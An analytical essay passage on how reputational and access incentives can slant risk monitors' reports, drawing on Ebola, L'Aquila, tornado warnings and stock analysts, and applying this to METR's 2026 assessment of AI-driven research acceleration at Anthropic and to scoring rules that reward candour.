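In 2014 WHO was slow to react to Ebola in West Africa. Guinea reported the outbreak in March, and within days the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called its spread unprecedented. WHO publicly played this down and did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. By then almost 1,000 people had died, and the outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000.

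Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency over Ebola in June 2014 but worried about angering the affected governments, hurting their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had also roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises. Some public-health experts have suggested that the criticism over 2009 also played a part in its hesitation. But in May 2014, while Ebola was spreading, WHO declared an international emergency over polio, which it would hardly have done if it were simply afraid of sounding alarms. Embarrassment over 2009 may have made officials give their other worries more weight, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

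WHO's reputation suffered most from the delay, which several reviews condemned. But Chan stayed until her term ended in 2017, and member states set up a new emergencies programme and a contingency fund, so an organisation can receive more money after missing an event even if its reputation suffers.

### Punished for reassurance

Prosecutors in the L'Aquila trial accused scientists of wrongly reassuring residents before an earthquake, although people often say the scientists were convicted for failing to predict it. In early 2009 a long series of small tremors had frightened residents of the Italian city, and Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, had alarmed them further with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March a government commission of experts met there. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that scientists saw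 no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people might go home and have a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Relatives had testified that people who normally slept outdoors after a tremor had stayed inside because of the official reassurance. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015.

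A series of tremors greatly raises the chance of a large earthquake over the next few days, but usually to less than 1%. Few cities would evacuate at that risk, so the commission had good reason not to call for an evacuation. But "less than 1%, and much higher than usual" differs from "no danger", and the formula with only F and M leaves out this difference. A monitor can warn, stay silent or reassure people, and reassuring them before a disaster does the most damage.

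The first verdict also made warnings look safer for the people who issue them. Luciano Maiani, the physicist then leading the commission, resigned because he thought it could no longer work calmly. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in Garfagnana, Tuscany, officials passed on a notice of possible further shocks, and thousands of people spent a night outside. No large earthquake came. Some Italian commentators blamed the trial for the warning, though officials might have issued it anyway.

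An AI monitor risks having its cautious statements misread. "We found no clear evidence of acceleration" can mean that the monitor searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that its data were inconclusive. If a headline reports this as "AI progress is not speeding up", the monitor has reassured readers without meaning to.

### Tornado warnings and rain forecasts

The cases so far are famous because something went badly wrong, so they provide little evidence about ordinary penalties. Weather services decide thousands of times a year whether to issue a warning. In 2018 Harold Brooks and James Correia studied American tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016, separating the quality of the warning system from the threshold at which forecasters issue a warning. Better radar can reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes, whereas a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed tornadoes.

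An invented example shows the size of the tradeoff. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 storms produce a tornado. Suppose also that forecasters score each storm on evidence that follows a bell curve, and that tornadic storms score two standard deviations higher on average.

| Threshold | Tornadoes with a warning, out of 40 | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 93 | 75% |
| Slightly stricter | 28 | 64 | 70% |
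| Much stricter | 20 | 22 | 52% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the slightly stricter one avoids about 11 false alarms for each additional missed tornado. Forecasters who make that move are implicitly treating a missed tornado as less than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

Brooks and Correia found that the false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings fell in 2012, but so did the share of tornadoes with a warning and the average lead time. From this pattern they inferred an apparent new emphasis on avoiding false alarms. A year earlier, a tornado had killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri. An official assessment found that many residents had not taken shelter at the first siren, partly because they had heard so many sirens before. The Weather Service also shortened its standard warnings around 2012, so pressure to cut false alarms may not account for the whole drop. This is still the best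 evidence here that an agency can improve its false-alarm record by missing more events.

Commercial forecasters have erred in the opposite direction, overstating the chance of rain. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Customers blame the forecaster for unexpected rain but feel lucky when they get unexpected sunshine. An executive at the company told Silver that an unbiased forecast would probably get it into trouble. Silver found the government's rain forecasts much better calibrated, perhaps because the government didn't have to worry about losing customers.

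The rain forecasts were slanted even though they were probabilities. The direction of the slant depends on what the audience complains about, since forecasters with much the same training overstated the chance of showers but came under pressure to issue fewer tornado warnings.

### Depending on the firms one assesses

Storms don't decide who may study them. An AI company can, and an evaluator that relies on inside information has to consider the company as well as the public. If a warning costs the monitor access worth A to it, it loses A whether or not the warning turns out to be right, and the basic threshold rises to

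p > (F + A)/(F + M)

If a false alarm (F) and a missed event (M) are equally bad for the monitor, and losing access is half as bad as either, the monitor waits until it is 75% sure before warning. Stronger evidence lowers the risk of a false alarm but doesn't protect access, so a monitor that considers losing access worse than missing an event won't warn even if it is certain.

Researchers have studied this dependence most closely among stock analysts. In 2003 Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik compared the earnings forecasts of some 12,000 analysts from 1983 to 2000 with the analysts' careers. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage. But among analysts of similar accuracy, those more optimistic than their peers also did better. For analysts covering companies whose shares their employer was selling, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered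 more.

Hong and Kubik studied rewards from employers who wanted to sell shares, and an AI evaluator's employer has nothing comparable to sell. In 2006 Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto looked at access to information. They found that after analysts gave a company a more favourable recommendation, their forecasts of its earnings became more accurate relative to those of analysts who gave a less favourable one. The pattern disappeared after Regulation Fair Disclosure banned selective briefings, which strongly suggests companies had been rewarding friendly analysts with information.

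Terence Lim argued in 2001 that an analyst might flatter a company in order to forecast more accurately. Suppose a monitor estimates how many times faster AI research is going. Its typical error is 0.5 without access to the company and 0.3 with access, but to keep that access it must shift every estimate by 0.2 in the direction the company prefers. The combined error is then √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36, so the monitor is still more accurate than it would be if it gave honest estimates without access. An audience that scored monitors only on accuracy would prefer the biased estimates and might never notice the bias.

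The parallel with AI is loose because companies nearly always want analysts to be optimistic about earnings, but it isn't clear whether an AI company wants a high or low estimate of acceleration. A high figure suggests both a strong business and a greater danger. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that when METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate, co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that a company had broken a safety commitment would be a harder test.

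### METR's terms in 2026

METR described its arrangements with companies in its reports, and the terms varied considerably within the year. In the spring it assessed four companies together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October it published Jurkovic and colleagues' review of part of Anthropic's August report, and in November it published its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic.

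| Work | What the company could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring report on four companies | Leave without announcement before approving its information; redact or anonymise non-public information; not veto the public report | Redactions, if METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| October review | Veto publication and redact any part | No redactions; minor changes of wording and method after company feedback |
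| November assessment | Redact non-public information | Whether the company had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

METR takes no payment for this work. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models, for the November assessment, and that METR used most of them for data analysis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens, according to METR. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are these companies' main product and are worth cash. Tokens do have cash value, but an evaluator can't test a model without using it, and tokens used for the evaluation don't enrich anyone at METR. They matter more because the company could take them away.

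In October, Anthropic went further, bringing six METR employees into its offices and giving them company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator should not hold shares in the company it assesses. But an evaluator that meets this criterion may still be unable to do its job if the company takes back the equipment.

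METR has been unusually open about the effect of this dependence. In the spring report, it stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the design of the process and some smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful editor would cut such claims, so the omissions may have done no harm. But METR did not discuss whether it applied the same standard to flattering claims, and if it didn't, the omissions favored the companies.

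The November assessment included a similar admission that METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Bot Mutiny also noted that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers know that the question went unanswered.

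SE Gyges doubts that disclosure is enough. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges's more serious objection is that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges replies that a bank can't send its supervisors home. This accurately describes a voluntary arrangement, but it doesn't show that METR has softened a finding to avoid removal.

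METR has published findings that a timid evaluator would have avoided. In May, it criticised the argument in Anthropic's February report and said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Alongside that review it published an updated version that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, but it recommended that readers use the original. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic had increased METR's access between the two reviews.

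So METR kept its place as a reviewer despite this kind of criticism. But a company might tolerate criticism of its arguments more readily than a finding that forced it to delay a product. METR also agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low, so we cannot tell from them what would happen if it disagreed.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, proposes publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. If evaluators have to explain what they saw and how they analysed it, outside scientists can judge which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. But the best evidence comes from the deepest access, which is also where companies have most to hide from competitors. Brinsa reports that McCandlish conceded that Anthropic's redactions in November had made METR's work harder to check,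 but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That reason may well be sincere, but readers can't check it without seeing the redacted material.

### Which costs are likely to be larger

In ordinary years, a false alarm probably hurts the reputation of a forecaster who works from public data more than a missed event does. A warning with a number and a date gives critics something to quote, while a missed acceleration may stay hidden in ambiguous data, and other forecasters will have missed it too. After a disaster, the missed event would do more damage. L'Aquila suggests that the harshest blame would fall on whoever had told people not to worry, so a monitor that anticipates this has good reason to avoid reassurance. It has less reason to warn, because a vague report protects it from blame for either error.

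Losing access probably matters more to an evaluator working inside a company than a false alarm or a missed event. The loss would hurt immediately, while a forecast may take years to be proved right or wrong. Expelling a well-known evaluator after a critical report would also hurt the company, because it would make news. The company could more easily refuse individual requests for data, as Anthropic was free to do during METR's November assessment, and readers would see only a slightly less detailed report.

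The risk of losing access would make an embedded evaluator require stronger evidence than an equally well-informed outsider before reporting findings the company dislikes, but would make little difference for findings the company already accepts. The evidence for this is mostly the analogy with stock analysts, plus METR's own account of its smaller decisions. Chen and Matsumoto could measure how analysts benefited from being friendly to companies because hundreds of them forecast the same quarterly earnings, and because a change in the law allowed a before-and-after comparison. AI has few evaluators, and the terms they work under change every few months. The agreement for METR's spring exercise would have let a company leave because it disliked a draft, without any public explanation.

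## Reports of faster AI progress in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In November it told investors that it had met the factor-of-2 threshold in its safety policy. Between the two statements, METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. METR also read a private version of the August report, so outsiders know something about how Anthropic described the same evidence to two audiences. Outsiders rarely have such information, so this is the best available case for comparing the reputational models with what AI monitors do.

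### The August report and its private version

The threshold concerns AI that automates research and development. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic could meet it either by building a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by doubling its pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects the doubling but hasn't yet measured it.

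According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic called this threshold a "potential early warning" in the August report. Anthropic was concerned about a feedback loop of AI improving AI, which could produce the equivalent of at least a thousandfold scale-up in a year.

The report covered models up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration but still considered the risk of the most serious harms low. The company gave reasons for thinking that AI had not yet doubled its pace. It was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up of 2025, though it thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. It also believed that AI had not caused the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026 that scored several months ahead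 of the trend.

Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

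METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

METR and Anthropic may therefore have believed nearly the same thing. If the estimate of 1.97 had a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%, or somewhat less if the estimate was more likely too high. Someone who had to answer yes or no, and cared only about being right, would have said no. But an early warning is meant for people who need to act before the odds are even. If failing to announce that the threshold had been crossed was three times as bad as announcing it too soon, Anthropic should have announced it at any probability above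 25%.

### What METR found in the autumn

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

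The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

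Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the pooled estimate could be a poor measure of Anthropic's progress.

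METR's headline reflects the view of most of its team, not just this index. They had also seen the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, and they judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone agreed, and readers can't tell from METR's wide range of 1.3 to 3 whether the dissenters favoured a lower or higher figure.

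The team also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

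Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause of the faster progress. One told METR that people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each would have taken a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders can't check these accounts against the redacted evidence, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

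### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly that autumn. Several appeared in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI had sped up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
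| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card (safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. Anthropic said it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The same amendment removed a sentence telling investors that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

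METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the two amendments. Anthropic had read it beforehand to redact it, so the company may have written the first amendment knowing what METR would report. On 6 November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

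### What forecasters had expected

METR had raised the possibility of such an acceleration in its review of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI might speed up research substantially well before that point, and asked for evidence that would show a change earlier. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Their surprise was unexpected to Mowshowitz, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

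AI Futures' forecasts were further off. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. This is roughly 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group now calculates that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario.

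These forecasters may not have been as wrong as they think. The 1.7 figure comes from METR's best guess, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.23, well inside the range Greenblatt expected. Nobody can properly score a forecast of acceleration against another uncertain estimate.

Forecasts on questions with clear answers give a better record. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and subject experts about future AI achievements. In 2025 it checked four of these questions and found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.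 Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, did so more. Reputation may have had nothing to do with this, because the institute published the results as group medians, so individuals had little public standing at stake. Superforecasters usually do well by relying heavily on how often similar things have happened before, but this makes their forecasts too low when progress speeds up.

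Other forecasts overestimated AI progress. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers expected AI tools to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and outside experts expected a cut of 38–39%. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, according to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education channel. The *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated progress in 2025. When its authors graded its predictions for that year, they found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as described. Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code was too early for most of the industry.

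Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and argued that the faster pace would end once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Progress at Anthropic, at least, had not slowed by October.

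The errors therefore run in both directions. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates later after a slow 2025 and then earlier in 2026. They may be overreacting to recent news, as competitors in a forecasting contest do, or the news may really have changed direction, but two reversals are too few to tell which.

### How well the reputational models fit

Anthropic's August wording looks shaded toward the expected answer. It also resembles the coarse reports in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, because "less than 2" is as true of 1.1 as of 1.97. A reader who thought every figure between 1 and 2 equally likely would have guessed 1.5. Anthropic was describing the same evidence in both versions, so weaker evidence can't explain why the public wording was vaguer. Something about the public audience probably explains it, but fear of looking wrong is only one possible reason.

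It is harder to argue that METR shaded its November figure. Suppose METR's audience expected a speed-up of 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range, and METR's data were as precise as that expectation. A shaded report of 2.0 would then mean that METR's honest estimate was 2.8, or about 2.3 if its data were three times as precise as the expectation. METR has published nothing that points to a best estimate that high, although the redacted evidence might.

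Exaggeration would be almost impossible to detect here. Under the same assumptions, a monitor in a forecasting contest would report 2.0 if its honest estimate were 1.85, or 1.96 with the more precise data. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, and rounding it to "about twice" makes as much difference as the contest would. METR could have led with the top of its range, but it also published the lower figure of 1.4 and stressed how much readers had to take on trust, which is evidence against a strong wish for attention.

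The boldest claims came from people reacting to METR's report. Lifland and colleagues' headline put an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all". They became known for a scenario set in that year, so they have more to gain than most forecasters if 2027 proves right. But they also announced that their own model had failed, and they had moved their dates later when progress seemed slow, which they would not have done if they only wanted to vindicate the scenario.

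METR criticised what Anthropic had already told the public, whereas a monitor that herded would have repeated it. METR and Anthropic did agree that catastrophic risk was low, but they had read the same data, so herding isn't needed to explain their agreement.

Herding is a more plausible description of what happened next. Within five days of METR's report, Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures group had all published alarming interpretations of it. Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, in which every author expects AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments. These writers had good reason to learn from METR, which had seen evidence they had not. But their warnings were not independent, because they rested on much the same evidence. Mowshowitz is a partial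 exception, since he had made most of his update before METR published.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, replots METR's chart and shows that the scores also fit a one-off jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone because the newest unreleased models kept to the faster trend, but dprkay's version combines a jump with faster progress. A pseudonymous writer risks very little by contradicting METR, so the post is weak evidence of whether another evaluator would dare to.

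The consequences of false alarms and missed events may help explain Anthropic's November statements. Investors can sue a company over serious risks that its prospectus leaves out, so a missed event does a company more harm there than in a voluntary risk report. Anthropic would therefore announce the threshold at a lower probability, even if its evidence had not changed. Critics will also find it hard to show that the determination was a false alarm, because Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

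### Explanations that don't involve reputation

Real uncertainty explains much of this record. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable choices of method, so honest people can disagree about it. The evidence also improved between August and November. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, and that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. A company that reported honestly each time could have first said "less than 2" and later said that the threshold was met. But neither uncertainty nor better evidence explains why the public and private versions differed in August, when the evidence was the same.

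Definitions explain some of the disagreement, because people used "speed-up" for several different quantities.

| Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | Growth in benchmark scores across all developers, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.7 | The part of Anthropic's overall speed-up due to AI, according to Lifland and colleagues |
| 1.9 | Growth in Anthropic's own benchmark scores, compared with the earlier rate |
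| About 10 | How much AI must speed up researchers to double overall progress, according to Cotra |
| About 12 | How much faster Anthropic's staff think AI makes their own work |

The last figure comes from informal polls on the company's messaging system, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In a separate survey of AI users, METR (2026) explained that such answers run high partly because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. They finish those tasks much faster without producing much more of value.

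Cotra nevertheless argues that a figure around 10 is compatible with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Some progress comes from more training compute, which AI researchers' ideas don't increase, so the ideas have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding ideas takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the estimate to roughly 10. She calls it very uncertain, and each step depends on a simple model.

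How much of the acceleration is due to AI is also open to dispute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power to run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. Quadrupling both would make progress four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. On this accounting, less than half of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI.

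One could reply that AI deserves some credit for computing power the company bought because AI had made it useful. A share just under half might also still be the "substantial part" that Anthropic's policy requires. The policy's wording is vague enough that two people with the same data could disagree about whether the company has met the threshold. Anthropic had also revised that wording shortly before August, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), so nobody had much practice applying it.

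The company may have left out the numbers for secrecy, since a precise estimate of acceleration could conceivably help other developers. But secrecy doesn't explain the August wording well. "Roughly two" would help a competitor hardly more than "less than two", and the company could have said that it might already have passed the threshold without revealing any technique.

The share offering gave Anthropic a commercial interest in what investors believed, but it isn't obvious whether reporting faster progress would have helped the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan while playing down how dangerous it might be. Investors who accepted that plan would welcome an acceleration, so a company that wanted only to impress them would have had no reason to understate it in August. If Anthropic had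 wanted only to avoid alarm, it would not have announced in November, nine days before its shares began trading, that it had met a safety threshold. Commercial motives can explain both statements only if Anthropic's interests changed in between, or if it wrote different documents to serve different interests.

Anthropic also had a more specific reason to hesitate in August to announce that it had met the threshold. Its policy lists safeguards that it plans to complete by the time it reaches the threshold, including ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI would search for threats. Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to finishing them. The announcement would have drawn attention to the unfinished safeguards, regardless of its effect on Anthropic's reputation as a forecaster.

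### Evidence that could separate the motives

One company's statements over three months can't show why it chose its words. The most direct evidence about August would be the drafts of the risk report, with the reasons for each change between the private and public versions. If lawyers or security staff removed the admission that Anthropic might have exceeded a factor of 2, reputation as a forecaster probably had little to do with it. If the people who wrote the report removed it because they might turn out to be wrong, the reputational models would look much stronger.

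It would help to know what each METR team member estimated before the project began, after seeing the data but before discussing it, and at the end. If the published figure was closer to the team's initial expectation than the average private estimate was, that would suggest the team toned down its finding, and if it was further away, that the team exaggerated it. If the estimates converged only after discussion, team members had influenced one another, though perhaps by sharing good arguments.

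More data from Anthropic would help show what really happened. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company began publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first and last measurements bear directly on Tadepalli's argument. Later benchmark scores will also test dprkay's version. The faster trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If part of the rise was a one-off jump, scores should climb by about 25 points over the following year instead of 29, assuming the pace doesn't change again.

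Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which provides a rough natural experiment. If the wish to sell shares had shaped the company's statements, the gap between what it tells the public and what it tells METR should change after that date, while a fear of looking wrong would presumably persist. The comparison would need several more pairs of public and private reports, preferably including some from companies that were not selling shares. METR has described only one pair in enough detail to compare.

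## Reporting rules that reward candour

A reporting rule can make slanting less rewarding even if nobody finds out why a monitor slanted its report. But each rule addresses a particular distortion, and a rule that stops monitors from shading their reports may encourage them to copy one another.

### Agreeing on a score in advance

An audience can remove the monitor's reason for shading by agreeing beforehand to judge it only on how far its published number is from the truth, not on what can be inferred from the number about its data. In the model Ottaviani and Sørensen use, the honest estimate then minimises the expected penalty, as long as the audience treats overestimates and underestimates alike. In the speed-up example, with a penalty equal to the squared error, the expected penalty is 0.08 if the monitor reports its honest estimate of 1.6 and 0.12 if it reports the shaded figure of 1.4.

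Proper scoring rules do the same for probabilities. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. In one common form, the score is 1 − (y − x)², where y is the published probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table applies this score to the monitor that started from a 5% prior, saw alarming data and now puts the chance of an acceleration at 17%.

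| Published probability | Score if progress accelerates | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 17% | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The monitor does best by publishing 17%. When it cared only about its reputation for good data, it did better by publishing 1%.

The squaring matters because, if the score fell in direct proportion to the gap, the monitor would do best by publishing 0%. Its average error would then be 17 percentage points, compared with 28 if it published its real estimate. A funder who chose that rule would be paying monitors to report small risks as zero.

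An audience will find it hard to keep its promise. Once the truth is known, anyone deciding which monitor to hire next has good reason to ask what each report revealed about the monitor's data. A contract can bind a funder but not newspaper readers. The reward must also be large enough to matter. In the table, the monitor loses less than 0.03 points by publishing 1%, and fear of an embarrassing headline could easily outweigh that.

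As *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) explains, a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the expert ignores how a report affects later ones. A monitor that publishes every quarter might withhold information now to keep a rival from using it in the next round.

### When the answer is slow or disputed

Nobody can score a forecast without an agreed answer. METR's benchmark estimates of the 2026 speed-up were 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 for all developers together. A forecast of 1.6 would beat a forecast of 2.0 if scored against 1.4, but lose if scored against 1.9. Forecasters and their audience therefore need to agree on the measure, the date and who decides if the data are ambiguous. Even then, the chosen test may be too easy for AI by the scoring date, since Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Narrower questions,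 such as a model's score on a particular benchmark by the end of the year, are easier to settle but reveal less about acceleration.

If checking every forecast takes too much work, the audience can check a few chosen at random. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of ways to reward honesty when the truth is hard to observe, points out that a proper score still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will calculate it. But the choice must not depend on what the monitor published, because if auditors investigated only warnings, monitors would again have a reason to stay quiet.

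Some outcomes would make the reward worthless. An adviser who gets paid only if the company stays solvent does best to report no risk of bankruptcy, whatever the true risk. A risk team paid in its own company's shares has a similar problem.

Another approach is to score forecasters against one another. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a version called reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who each completed ten forecasting tasks. Some participants received no incentive, some earned more for being close to the true outcome, and others earned more for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. Participants rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' answers made significantly more accurate forecasts than those with no incentive.

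The participants may have assumed that superforecasters knew more than they did themselves, so predicting the superforecasters' answers was much the same as predicting the truth. A monitor with inside information knows more than the people whose estimates it is scored against. If only METR had seen Anthropic's records, a score based on other people's estimates would reward METR for leaving the records out of its own estimate. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game in which two players label the same picture and win if their labels match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player may not know the species.

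Scoring forecasters against one another avoids having to wait for the outcome but encourages herding. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann does not yet recommend using them in policy. The evidence that they work is sparse, and most are so complicated that people can't see how honesty benefits them.

A reviewer can also judge a report's argument before the outcome is known. In May 2026, METR faulted the argument in Anthropic's February report but accepted its conclusion. Such reviews take months instead of years, and they reduce the reward for a lucky guess. But a reviewer who shares the author's assumptions may miss the same mistakes, and may be harsher on surprising findings than on expected ones.

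### Writing estimates down first

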